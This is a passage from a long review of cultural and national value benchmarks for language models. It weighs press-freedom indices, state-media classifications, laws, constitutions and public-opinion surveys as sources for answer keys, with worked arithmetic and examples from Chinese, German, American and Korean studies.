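| Hong Kong | 140 | 39.49 | Very serious |
| Mainland China | 178 | 13.85 | Very serious |

An average score can hide the differences that matter most to a benchmark builder. Suppose one country scores 80 on the political and legal indicators, 60 on the economic and sociocultural ones, and 20 on safety, because criminal gangs attack reporters. Another scores 100 on safety, 60 on the legal and sociocultural indicators, and 40 on the political and economic ones, because its journalists work for the president's friends. Both countries average 60, but the second one's newspapers are probably more one-sided. To judge how one-sided the text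 is, a benchmark builder should look at the political and economic scores separately.

Some changes in the index have little to do with what newspapers print. RSF (2026) reports that the United States fell seven places this year. According to Modern Ghana's *Press freedom at lowest level in 25 years, warns Reporters Without Borders* (2026), RSF blamed President Trump's attacks on the press and drastic cuts to American international broadcasting. Neither could have affected a *New York Times* article from 2004. Euronews (2026) reports that RSF criticized Germany's national security laws for protecting journalists and their sources less than European law requires. Weak protection is a serious problem for reporters, but it does not show which opinions German newspapers leave out.

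V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks about content more directly. Its experts rate each country's media on separate questions, such as whether the government censors them, how many major outlets routinely criticise it, and whether journalists censor themselves. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem combines their ratings with a statistical model instead of simply averaging them. The model estimates how strict and how consistent each expert is, using ratings from experts who cover several countries and ratings that many experts give to the same descriptions of imaginary countries. It then estimates the country's level on each question, with a margin of uncertainty.

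One V-Dem question is especially relevant to value benchmarks because it concerns the range of political perspectives in the major media. At the lowest level, the media represent only the government's perspective. At the second, they also represent a government-approved opposition. At the third, they represent a variety of perspectives but systematically ignore at least one that is important in the society. At the highest level, every important perspective appears in at least one major outlet.

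V-Dem's ratings go back to 1900, so a builder could look up the American media in 2004 or the German media in 1938 instead of applying today's score to old articles. But even the highest rating for range of perspectives does not mean that the media represent them in proportion to how many people hold them. If four fifths of citizens held an opinion that only one of ten major newspapers supported, the country could still get the top rating. A builder who collected all ten newspapers would mostly find the minority's opinion.

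### Classifying individual outlets

RSF and V-Dem rate countries, so their scores don't distinguish *People's Daily* from a commercial newspaper in Shanghai. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* describes a method for classifying individual outlets, which uses three tests to place each one in one of seven categories. The monitor is a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), which also produced the study of Hungarian media companies' finances.

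| Category | Does the state pay at least half the budget? | Does the state own the outlet or appoint most of its board? | Does the state control coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captured public or state-managed | No, or unproven | Yes | Yes |
| Captured private | Indirect dependence, such as contracts or advertising | No | Yes |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | Yes | Yes | No |
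| Independent, state-funded | Yes | No | No |
| Independent, state-managed | No | Yes | No |
| Independent public | No | No | No |

The last column is the most useful for a value benchmark, but State Media Monitor calls it the hardest to assess. Its researchers look for rules that bind managers and for independent oversight, such as an ombudsman. They also rely on interviews with local experts and journalists. In *Independence Under Siege*, Dragomir and Jasin (2025) classified 606 outlets in 170 countries this way and found that governments controlled or had captured 512 of them, while only 19 were in the independent public category.

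State Media Monitor's scheme is the best tool for comparing outlets, but it covers only some of NaVAB's sources. It clearly separates the BBC from *People's Daily*. It leaves out CNN and the *New York Times* because it includes private outlets only if the state has captured them, and State Media Monitor warns against confusing capture with ordinary political bias, which exists almost everywhere. The scheme also excludes the Chinese foreign ministry and the Hong Kong press office because they are parts of government, not media companies.

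### When a source changes category

A source's relationship to its government can change quickly. A benchmark builder looking for an American counterpart to Chinese state media might well choose Voice of America, which the US Agency for Global Media, a federal agency, runs for audiences abroad. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) classes the agency as independent, state-funded and state-managed from 2022 to 2024, and as state-controlled since 2025.

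In March 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to reduce its work to the legal minimum. Dragomir and Jasin describe how the administration then took direct control, froze funds and purged the management. Funding cuts alone do not prove editorial control, but State Media Monitor bases its 2026 classification on reports of interference in the news. The executive in charge of Voice of America's Persian service reportedly urged editors not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Four journalists are suing the agency, alleging that managers made Voice of America publish White House talking points almost word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

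Federal law has required officials to respect the broadcasters' professional independence throughout this time, so a benchmark builder who relied on the law would have missed the change.

Applying the new category to old articles can also be misleading. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million articles from state and public media and labelled each outlet with its 2025 category, whatever the article's date. Under the 2025 categories, about nine million (58.3%) of the 15.7 million English-language pages from American state media came from controlled outlets. None of the same pages would have been labelled that way under the 2024 categories.

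Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and checked how much it affected their main trend. Controlled outlets' share of all English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025 using 2025 categories, and from 33% to 82% using 2022 categories. The trend holds either way, but a benchmark builder who uses a single outlet could be badly wrong about that outlet. South Korea's public broadcaster KBS, for instance, went from captured in 2024 to independent in 2025. Labeling every article with the outlet's category in the year it appeared would solve this.

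An outlet can also change category while its editorial control stays the same. State Media Monitor's *China* explains that the news agency Xinhua moved from state-controlled to captured public this year because its accounts showed that the state supplied only about a third of its income. The party controls Xinhua as firmly as before, and the monitor warns that "captured" never means semi-independent. Dragomir and Jasin report that general taxation is one option for replacing the BBC's licence fee in Britain. That change could make the BBC fail the monitor's funding test and leave the independent public category, even if its editors kept all their freedom.

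### What press-freedom scores cannot correct

Press freedom scores, such as Germany's 82 and China's 14, measure the conditions in which journalists work. They are not enough to justify trusting Germany's answer key and discounting China's, because free media can still misrepresent the public, as German coverage of abortion has done.

A low score also does not mean that citizens reject what their newspapers print. *People's Daily* may well praise some policies that most Chinese citizens support, although confirming this would require evidence beyond its articles.

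The scores do help a builder interpret a lack of published objections to a policy. Where critics risk prison, as in Russia, that lack means little. In a large and varied collection from a free press, it is some evidence that few people with access to the media object, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

Expert judgement adds uncertainty too. RSF does not name the people who answer its questionnaire, and critics say there are too few of them. Counting abuses can also make a country look freer than it is if its journalists are too frightened to publish anything that would get them arrested. In 2026 Qatar ranks 75th and India 157th. Yet the pages from Qatari state media in Li and colleagues' data all come from controlled outlets, while India has a large private press in many languages. A benchmark builder who chose sources by rank would prefer Qatari text to Indian text, even though it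 probably contains a narrower range of opinion.

*The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026), published in the French geopolitics magazine Conflits, raises the broader objection that the ranking can unintentionally reflect a particular, often Western, view of the world. This might matter when two countries have similar scores but different traditions of journalism. It is much less likely to explain the gap of more than 65 points between Germany and China. State Media Monitor also found no independent governing board at any of the Chinese organisations it examined.

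### Equal scores with different meanings

Claude 3.5 scores about 91% on the multiple-choice questions for both the Chinese and the American official statements. These scores more likely measure plausible wording than agreement. If they did measure agreement, the Chinese score would mean that the model agrees with the party and government on about 91% of questions. The American score would mean that it agrees about as often with what two private newsrooms printed in their own voice, or with an editorial board if the builder had used only editorials. Neither score would show how often the model agrees with Chinese or American citizens.

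Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer. Let a be the share of questions on which the model agrees with the source, and q the share on which the source agrees with most citizens. The model's agreement with most citizens, c, must then be within 1 − a of q:

q − (1 − a) ≤ c ≤ q + (1 − a).

The model gives the same answer as the source on a share a of the questions, so only the remaining share, 1 − a, can make its result differ from the source's.

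A model that agrees with each of two countries' sources on 90% of questions would get the same benchmark score for both, even if it represents one country's citizens much better. If the first country's source agrees with most citizens on 90% of questions, the model agrees with most citizens on 80% to 100%. If the second country's source agrees with most citizens on only 60%, the model agrees with most citizens on 50% to 70%.

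Ju and colleagues do not estimate q for any of their sources, and a press-freedom index does not measure it. To estimate q, a benchmark builder would have to compare the source's answers with evidence of what citizens think about the same subjects.

### Is the most authoritative source a fair equivalent?

One could defend NaVAB's choices by arguing that sources should play the same role in each country even if their owners differ. In China, the party's newspaper is the authoritative guide to what the political system stands for. The United States has no such newspaper, so the nearest equivalent might be a leading private one. Using White House press releases could be less fair, because a president speaks for one party and perhaps half the voters, and may leave office after four years.

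It is reasonable not to insist on identical institutions, because researchers who compare countries often have to match things by function. A president in one country, for example, may have the powers of a prime minister in another. It is harder to say what each source is authoritative about. A reader can establish the Communist Party's position from *People's Daily*, but can't establish what Americans value from the *New York Times*, which many American conservatives would say doesn't speak for them at all.

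Choosing one or two authoritative sources per country also assumes that every country has a central authority on values. That assumption fits a one-party state much better than a democracy, where parties, churches, courts and newspapers compete to say what the nation stands for. To represent that competition, an American collection would need outlets that disagree with each other, including conservative ones. NaVAB lists no conservative outlets for the United States, though its CNN dataset may include articles from the *Daily Mail*, a conservative British newspaper.

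A fairer comparison would first choose whose voice to record, then look for it in every country. A builder who wants governments' positions could compare the Chinese foreign ministry's answers to journalists with the US State Department's press briefings, and the British, French and German foreign ministries also answer journalists' questions. If the builder wants newspapers that depend on readers, the *New York Times* is closer to a Chinese commercial newspaper than to *People's Daily*. The Worlds of Journalism Study, an international research project on journalists, describes how commercial media in China grew after the market reforms of the 1980s under a "controlled pluralism" that left room for investigative reporting. The match would still be imperfect because the Chinese commercial papers operate under state oversight, unlike the *Times*.

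Even well-matched government sources would change for different reasons. An American answer key based on State Department briefings could reverse on some questions after a presidential election, even if most citizens had kept their opinions. A Chinese key would be more likely to change when the party's leaders adopted a new policy, which also would not show whether citizens had changed their opinions. The benchmark's builder would need to collect briefings from the same years in every country and record who was in power.

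## Do official statements and laws express what citizens value?

A benchmark builder can take the answer key from government statements, statutes or a constitution instead of newspapers. The key then doesn't depend on which speakers journalists choose or on the interests of newspaper owners. It is also easy to check, because a law has a date, a known author and an exact wording. But citizens may disagree with what their institutions have adopted.

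### Hand-picked statements in five languages

*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) contains 699 hand-collected statements about immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. The statements are in German, French, Italian, Turkish and English and come from nine national contexts, counting French-speaking and English-speaking Canada separately. Team members with native or near-native command of each language chose statements that took a clear position.

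Pistilli and colleagues describe their sources as official and authoritative, but they also used news agencies, campaign groups and political parties. In one statement, the far-right AfD demands an end to the legal and social privileges of Turkish citizens in Germany. In another, Arcigay, an Italian LGBTQI organisation, accuses prime minister Giorgia Meloni's majority of propaganda. Neither statement is a national position, so a benchmark that rewarded models for agreeing with them would not be measuring agreement with a nation's values.

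CIVICS has no answer key, so it does not score models on how well they match a country's values. Pistilli and colleagues wanted to see how models' responses vary between languages, topics and sources, and they advise against using the dataset to promote political positions. Even with an answer key, countries would be hard to compare, because Germany has 183 statements and the United Kingdom has only 15, all on immigration or surrogacy.

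In one experiment, five chatbots answered whether each statement was true and explained why. One of them, Command-R, then rated how far each answer agreed with the statement. The chatbots differed most over statements from the AfD, Arcigay and the CHP, a Turkish opposition party. They probably differed less over government documents because many of these express aims that few people reject, such as making a modern country accessible to disabled people.

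Asking a model whether a statement is true also works badly for legal text. One British item states that a surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth. Command-R called this true and mentioned the United Kingdom, while a Mistral model answered that it depends on the jurisdiction. Both answers are reasonable, but neither shows whether the model thinks the law is good.

Translating the German statements into English also raised the number of times the chatbots refused to respond, from 29 to 77. If refusals counted as disagreement, the same models would seem further from German institutions when tested in English.

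### The German constitution as a standard

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models for use in the German public sector. They work for Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that makes German passports. Most of their benchmark covers tasks such as summarising documents, but one part tests models against the constitution, the Grundgesetz.

The benchmark uses Germany's constitution rather than party programmes because parties adjust their positions to current issues, while a constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds majority. The benchmark paper also says that basic rights cannot be amended at all, which is wrong. The constitution protects certain principles from amendment, including human dignity and democracy, but parliament restricted the basic right to asylum in 1993. The benchmark's eight values are human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy, the rule of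 law, social justice, peace and intercultural understanding, and environmental protection, which was added to the constitution only in 1994.

For each value, the model has to write a contribution to a political talk show. There are five versions of the prompt (neutral, critical, positive, negative and controversial), and the model answers each one ten times, which makes 400 texts per model. A judge model, GPT-4o Mini, labels every text as for the value, neutral or against it. If P of the ten texts are for the value and N are neutral, the score is

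(2P + N) / 20.

A score of 1 means that all ten texts favoured the value, and 0 means that all ten opposed it. Dalerci and colleagues also labelled the texts with a second program, GottBERT, which they had trained on the reasons German parties give for their policies.

No model's answers clearly opposed the constitution's values. Average scores ranged from 0.545 to 0.986 with GPT-4o Mini as the judge and from 0.536 to 0.904 with GottBERT. GPT-4o Mini gave its lowest scores for freedom, with a median of 0.83 for European models and 0.67 for Chinese ones.

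However, the two judges often rated the same texts differently. Qwen3 30B, a Chinese model, scored 0.978 with one judge and 0.606 with the other. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.979 and 0.644. These gaps are about twice as large as the gap between European and Chinese models on freedom, so the regional difference is weak evidence.

It is also unclear whether a high score is good. Dalerci and colleagues explain that texts with arguments on both sides tend to count as neutral. A model that weighs freedom against public safety, as German courts routinely do, would therefore score lower than one that only praises freedom. The researchers leave open whether the high scores reflect real alignment or a habit of writing positively.

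The constitution is the right target for a German public agency, because it binds the agency whatever citizens think. But a test of general approval for its values is too easy. Both sides of the abortion dispute appeal to the constitution, and a model could score 1.0 on human dignity while taking either side. A harder test would give the model a case the Constitutional Court has decided and check whether it can apply the ruling.

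Dalerci and colleagues use the constitution as a proxy for citizens' values when they interpret the regional results. They tentatively suggest that European models absorb "German (and European) values" in training. To support this, they would need to know what Germans and other Europeans value.

Another part of the benchmark avoids this problem by testing whether a model knows official positions, without requiring the model to share them. It uses 4,788 positions of 64 parties from the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool that helps Germans compare their views with party positions before an election. The model has to predict whether a given party would agree with a proposition, and the best models were right 67.1% of the time.

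### China's core socialist values

The Chinese Communist Party adopted a list of twelve "core socialist values" in 2012. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the nation. Freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society, while patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness are for individuals.

Several Chinese benchmarks use this list, sometimes under another name. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) calls the twelve values "Chinese Social Values" and describes them as "the fundamental value systems embedded in Chinese society". This name presents a party's list as the values of a population. GPT-4o Mini generated the paper's test questions. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) keeps the new name in later work on steering models towards the same values.

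Most Chinese people probably value integrity and friendliness, as most people do everywhere. They are more likely to disagree about what a word like "democracy" requires, and the official meaning can easily end up in the test. *ABench* (2026) selects questions with "strong Chinese characteristics" by searching for keywords, including the National Security Law, the Anti-Espionage Law and party slogans such as "Whole-Process People's Democracy" and the "Chinese Dream". This search could easily miss a question about whether adult children should live near their ageing parents, though that question may matter more to Chinese families than any of the slogans.

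*C-VARC* does more than these to check its content with people. Its 257,609 rules express the twelve values as practical guidance. About 27% of the candidate rules came from two English-language collections grounded mainly in Western settings, after a Chinese model had filtered them for fit with the framework. The rest came from Chinese sources, including *People's Daily* and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Forty annotators reviewed 36,000 rules and were supposed to rewrite any that conflicted with the framework, where possible. They found only 204 conflicts, but the procedure shows that the framework took precedence over the sources, since a Zhihu user's opinion that contradicted it would be replaced with the opposite opinion.

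Five other people with Chinese cultural backgrounds then answered 170 questions on six sensitive themes. Each question offered an answer from *C-VARC*, one from a Western collection and a distractor. On politics, the five chose the *C-VARC* answer 86% of the time on average, though one chose it only 68% of the time. Seven language models averaged 57%. The three Chinese models among them chose it at least 80% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it 29% of the time.

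Five people are too few to represent China, and the choice of answers also limits the result. Someone who prefers the *C-VARC* answer to an American one might prefer a third answer that many Chinese citizens favor and the party rejects. *C-VARC* cautions that its corpus does not represent all values or individual preferences in Chinese society.

*Adversarial Alignment* (2026) uses a more openly political scoring rule. It covers sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity, and a model scores each answer from 1 to 5 by how well it fits China's "mainstream ideology and values". An answer gets 1 point if it completely contradicts those values, fails to represent "the position of the Chinese side" or contains false information. A factual mistake and an accurate criticism of the government could therefore receive the same score. The rule partly measures agreement with one side's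 position in international disputes, although "mainstream" suggests values that most people share.

Developers in China have a practical reason to run such tests. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China set safety requirements for public chatbots and similar services. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks, eight of which fall under content that violates the core socialist values.

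An annex recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, with at least 50 for each of the eight. The annex is marked "for reference", so the pass rate is a firmer requirement than the number of questions. It also recommends 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so the regulators apparently want chatbots to discuss these subjects rather than avoid them entirely.

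The eight risks have little to do with the twelve values. They include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, promoting separatism, and spreading pornography or harmful false information. None of them concerns dedication at work or friendliness to neighbours. Passing mostly shows that a model does not produce forbidden content. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, concludes that such standards reflect the leadership's worry about output the party finds objectionable, but is unsure how closely companies will follow them.

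A company that wants to offer a chatbot in China has a good reason to measure whether it complies with the country's rules on AI-generated content. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) measures this, as its title says, with 2,303 questions. Chinese models did better than foreign ones, especially on core socialist values and the constitution, but some of the high scores came from refusing borderline questions. A refusal can satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't show which values a model holds or whether Chinese citizens share them.

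### The same positions as a warning sign

The US government also tests models against official Chinese positions, but it treats agreement as a fault. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

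CAISI (2025) later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. Its "CCP alignment score" is the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers align with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English.

Unlike "Chinese values", this label identifies whose position the test records. It keeps readers from mistaking the 26% for the share of questions on which Kimi agrees with Chinese people. A benchmark should also report the language it uses, because one model gave quite different results in two languages.

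CAISI is less careful when it describes the same score as a measure of censorship. A model might repeat a talking point because its developer suppressed the alternatives or because the point was common in its Chinese training text, and the score does not distinguish between the two. CAISI is also not a neutral judge, since its announcement of the DeepSeek results includes the commerce secretary's praise for an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A foreign user might also want to know how often models repeat misleading American narratives, which the published scores do not cover.

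These tests are not a regular series. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost but has no narrative score.

### How often does policy match majority opinion?

None of these benchmarks measures how often its official source matches public opinion. Political scientists have studied this question for decades, mostly in the United States.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. They recorded whether the government made each change within four years, and estimated support for it among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile of income.

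When 80% of the American public favoured a policy change, the federal government adopted it only about 43% of the time. A benchmark builder who inferred American values from federal policy would therefore have recorded the minority's answer on more than half of these questions. The adoption rate is low partly because any federal law is hard to pass. An old policy can survive because its few supporters control one committee or because Congress is busy with something else.

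The study is better known for its findings on who influences policy. In a statistical model that included every group, the estimated effect on policy was 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. Many readers concluded that the government ignores what most Americans want and does what the rich want.

Rich and middle-class Americans usually want the same policies. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data Gilens and Page had used and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page replied that average citizens have little power if they get what they want only when richer people want it too.

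A benchmark builder does not need to settle this dispute, because it is about who influences policy, and an answer key only has to match what citizens think. If the rich and the middle class agree on 90% of policies, a key that favoured the rich would often be right about the middle class too. The 43% figure is a problem whichever side is right about influence.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips directly measured how well state policies match public opinion. They studied 39 policies in areas such as abortion, education, health care and law enforcement. National polls have too few respondents in small states, so Lax and Phillips estimated opinion in each state with a statistical model. The model predicted how support varies with people's demographic characteristics and state, and they weighted its predictions by how many people of each demographic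 type live in each state.

Lax and Phillips found that US state policy matched majority opinion 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. They also found policy highly responsive to opinion: a state was more likely to have a policy if more of its people supported it. Both findings can be true if, for example, support for a policy ranges from 55% to 75% across the states and only states with at least 65% support adopt it. Policy then follows opinion closely, but every state below 65% lacks a policy that most of its people want.

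The 48% figure is an estimate of q, the share of questions on which a source agrees with most citizens. If a model matched state policy on 90% of yes-or-no questions like these, it would match the majority on between 38% and 58% of them. The range would be higher for a random sample of laws, which would include laws that nearly everyone supports and pollsters rarely ask about, such as those against theft. But a value benchmark needs contested questions, where law is the least reliable guide to opinion.

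These are American results, and a country with fewer obstacles to legislation might do better. But in *Not Just Money* (2021), Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that political decisions in Germany also followed the preferences of richer citizens more closely than those of poorer ones.

### Do politicians know what their voters think?

Politicians often claim to speak for the public, and a benchmark pipeline could easily collect these claims as evidence of national values. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron tested how accurately politicians perceive their constituents' opinions. They surveyed 3,765 American state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 about constituents' views on nine issues, and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in the same districts.

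Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans by much more. In an earlier paper on the 2012 survey, Broockman and Skovron estimated that conservative politicians' average error was over 20 percentage points. They suggest that politicians overestimated this support partly because Republican citizens had become especially likely to contact them.

Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found the same bias in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Most of the 866 representatives they interviewed for *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?* (2024) overestimated how conservative the public was. In *Inaccurate Politicians* (2023), Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues report that politicians in the same four countries were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion, and that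 they also misjudged the opinions of their own parties' voters.

As with captured newspapers, collecting more statements would not remove this shared error. But the studies concern what politicians believe about voters, and a politician who misjudges the public may still vote the way the public wants. A minister's speech is still good evidence of the government's position, but poor evidence that the nation agrees, even when the minister says it does.

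### Laws that no longer fit, or never did

Like German abortion law, the death penalty article in the constitution of the German state of Hesse stayed in place after most citizens had stopped supporting it. The federal constitution abolished the death penalty in 1949, which made the article ineffective and left politicians little reason to remove it. When voters had the chance to delete it in 2018, about 83% voted to do so. A program that extracted value statements from Hesse's constitution in 2017 would have recorded support for executions.

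Law can also move ahead of public opinion. France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when about 62% of people in a national poll wanted to keep it. An answer key based on French law would have been wrong about the majority view that year, so checking that a law is recent is not enough to show that most citizens agree with it.

Another problem with constitutions is that governments may not follow them. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg compared constitutional promises with government practice between 1981 and 2010. For each of fifteen rights, they recorded whether a country's constitution contained it and used human rights indicators to judge whether the government respected it. They call a constitution a sham if it promises many rights that the state does not deliver.

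China's official texts can support conflicting benchmark answers. Article 35 of its constitution grants citizens freedom of speech, of the press and of demonstration. An answer key based on that article would expect a model to agree that Chinese citizens may demonstrate against their government. A question bank written for the national standard might classify the same answer as a threat to social stability. Both the constitution and the standard are official, so "official Chinese values" is too vague a label for either benchmark.

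Law and Versteeg measured what governments do, not what people think. Citizens may care deeply about a right their government ignores, and protesters sometimes quote the constitution for that reason. A sham constitution could happen to be closer to public opinion than the government's own statements are, but nobody could tell this from the text.

### When official text is the right choice

One argument for official sources is that voters choose an elected government and can remove it, which gives its positions a democratic authority that a newspaper's lack. Such a government has also had to turn vague wishes into a budget and laws, which survey respondents never have to do.

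But a mandate to govern does not mean that a majority supports each policy. The following example, known as Ostrogorski's paradox, has two parties, three issues and five equal groups of voters. Each voter supports the party they agree with on more issues.

| Share of voters | Taxes | Immigration | Energy | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Party A | Party A | Party B | Party A |
| 20% | Party A | Party B | Party A | Party A |
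| 20% | Party B | Party A | Party A | Party A |
| 20% | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |
| 20% | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |

Party A could win an election with 60% of the vote even if 60% of voters preferred Party B's position on taxes, 60% preferred it on immigration, and 60% preferred it on energy. A benchmark built from Party A's programme would then misstate the majority's view on all three issues. Real elections are rarely this extreme, but even a fair one doesn't guarantee that the winner's programme matches majority opinion on any particular issue.

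Another argument is that majority opinion can be a bad standard. A benchmark based on it would reward models for endorsing the mistreatment of an unpopular minority wherever most people supported that mistreatment. Constitutions exist partly to prevent this, by protecting some rights from ordinary majorities. Someone who wants models to respect those rights has a good reason to base the benchmark on the constitution, precisely because it can differ from public opinion.

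A constitution can restrict minorities as well as protect them. In 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets, which became part of the constitution. A benchmark answer key taken from the Swiss constitution would therefore include a rule that a majority imposed on a religious minority. A benchmark builder who mainly wants to protect minorities should select the relevant rights and defend that selection, rather than assume that every constitutional article protects them.

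Benchmarks have the strongest reason to use official text when an institution has to follow it. If a woman asks a German public agency's chatbot about abortion, the chatbot should explain the counselling rule and the three-day wait, even though most Germans disagree with the law behind them. An answer based on a survey could get her or her doctor into legal trouble. The chatbot can explain the law without endorsing it, so the benchmark should test only whether it describes and applies the law correctly.

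A company that offers a general chatbot to Germans must also obey the law, but the law does not require the chatbot's answers to match the legislature's view of abortion. Statutes and ministry statements are only a stand-in for users' values, and the American evidence suggests they are a poor one on contested questions. To find out whether the model reflects its users' values, the company would have to ask them or a sample of the public.

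## Do surveys record citizens' values any better?

Pollsters can reach people who would never get into a newspaper. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of being chosen. In a quota sample, which is cheaper, the pollster recruits people until their ages, incomes and regions match the census. A random sample of 1,000 puts most percentages within about 3 points of the true figure, whether the country has five million people or a billion.

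A survey-based benchmark can use the percentage of respondents who chose each answer as distributional labels, which keep minority opinions in the answer key. The builder asks a model the same questions and calculates how far its answers are from the country's.

### Early survey benchmarks

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, wrote 2,203 of them for its Global Attitudes surveys, and the other 353 came from the World Values Survey. The researchers recorded the probability that one of Anthropic's models assigned to each option and compared it with the share of people in each country who chose that option.

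The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also more one-sided than people's answers. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. A benchmark that recorded only the majority view would probably have marked the model's answer as correct for the United States.

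Telling the model to answer as a Russian moved its answers closer to Russians' on average, but sometimes produced a stereotype. For example, the model gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. About 31% of Russians had chosen that answer, the same share as in the United States.

For the South Korean benchmark *KorNAT*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) based the questions on news but surveyed citizens for the answers. They took most of their topics from words that appeared often in the articles of 54 Korean press companies between August 2022 and July 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo drafted questions from news articles on each topic, and two rounds of human editors revised them. The answers came from 6,174 Koreans, with an average of 219 responses to each of 4,000 questions.

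Older people were hard to recruit on the online platform. Those aged 60 and over are 20% of Korea's population but were 11.5% of respondents, so weighting by age alone would count each of their answers about 1.7 times. Lee and colleagues also weighted for gender, education, income and region. They put the average margin of error at 5.5 percentage points, which is probably too low, because weighting can't correct for other differences between online volunteers and people of the same age and income.

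On each question, a model's score is the share of Koreans who gave the same answer. Because Koreans disagree, even a model that always picked the most popular of the five options would average only 0.450. Google's PaLM-2 came closest with 0.331. Training on a country's text evidently didn't guarantee agreement with its people. HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company Naver had trained on a large amount of Korean text, scored 0.253, although it was easily the best at KorNAT's separate test of Korean school knowledge.

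Lee and colleagues also checked their scores against people's preferences, which Ju and colleagues did not do for NaVAB. They showed Koreans answers from PaLM-2 and Llama-2. Llama-2 was the weakest model when they merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". On 94 of the 100 questions, most people preferred PaLM-2's answer.

However, a benchmark builder can still distort good survey data. One of KorNAT's scoring rules replaces the whole distribution with "neutral" if neither agreement nor disagreement passes 50%. If 45% of Koreans agree with a statement, 45% disagree and 10% are neutral, the answer key becomes "neutral", which 90% of them did not choose. HyperCLOVA X, which often gives neutral answers, had the best score under this rule.

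### Closer to Chile than to Egypt

More recent studies cover more countries and models and mostly confirm the tilt that Durmus and colleagues found. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) used 144 questions from the latest World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They asked eight models to state what percentage of people would choose each option. A score of 1 means the model's percentages match a country's exactly.

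For the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the United States scored 0.897 and Chile 0.895, with Canada also in the top six. Myanmar scored 0.788 and Egypt 0.786, and China was in the bottom six. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in ten Chinese and ten American models, all of which answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. This is hard to reconcile with Ju and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen's answers favor the Chinese government, unless the government's positions differ greatly from what Chinese people tell pollsters.

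A high score can also mean that a country's opinions are close to the world average. Liu and colleagues tested this by scoring the average human distribution against each country in the same way. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were close to DeepSeek-R1 but even closer to the average human, so it would be misleading to say that the model has absorbed Chilean values in particular. Myanmar, Egypt and Libya were also further from the model than from the average human, so unusual opinions alone do not explain their low scores.

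The studies disagree about whether the language of the question matters. Durmus and colleagues found that asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring their model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. In Liu and colleagues' tests, switching language helped in over 82% of cases. For DeepSeek-R1, asking in Chinese and telling it to answer as a Chinese person raised China's score from 0.817 to 0.883. Haslett and colleagues report that Chinese prompts and Chinese personas only slightly reduced the lean toward American opinion. These last two results are compatible, because a model can move closer to Chinese opinion and still be closer to American opinion.

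All these studies compare a model with whole countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, instead compared ten models with each of the 50,116 people in the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, a person's score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options.

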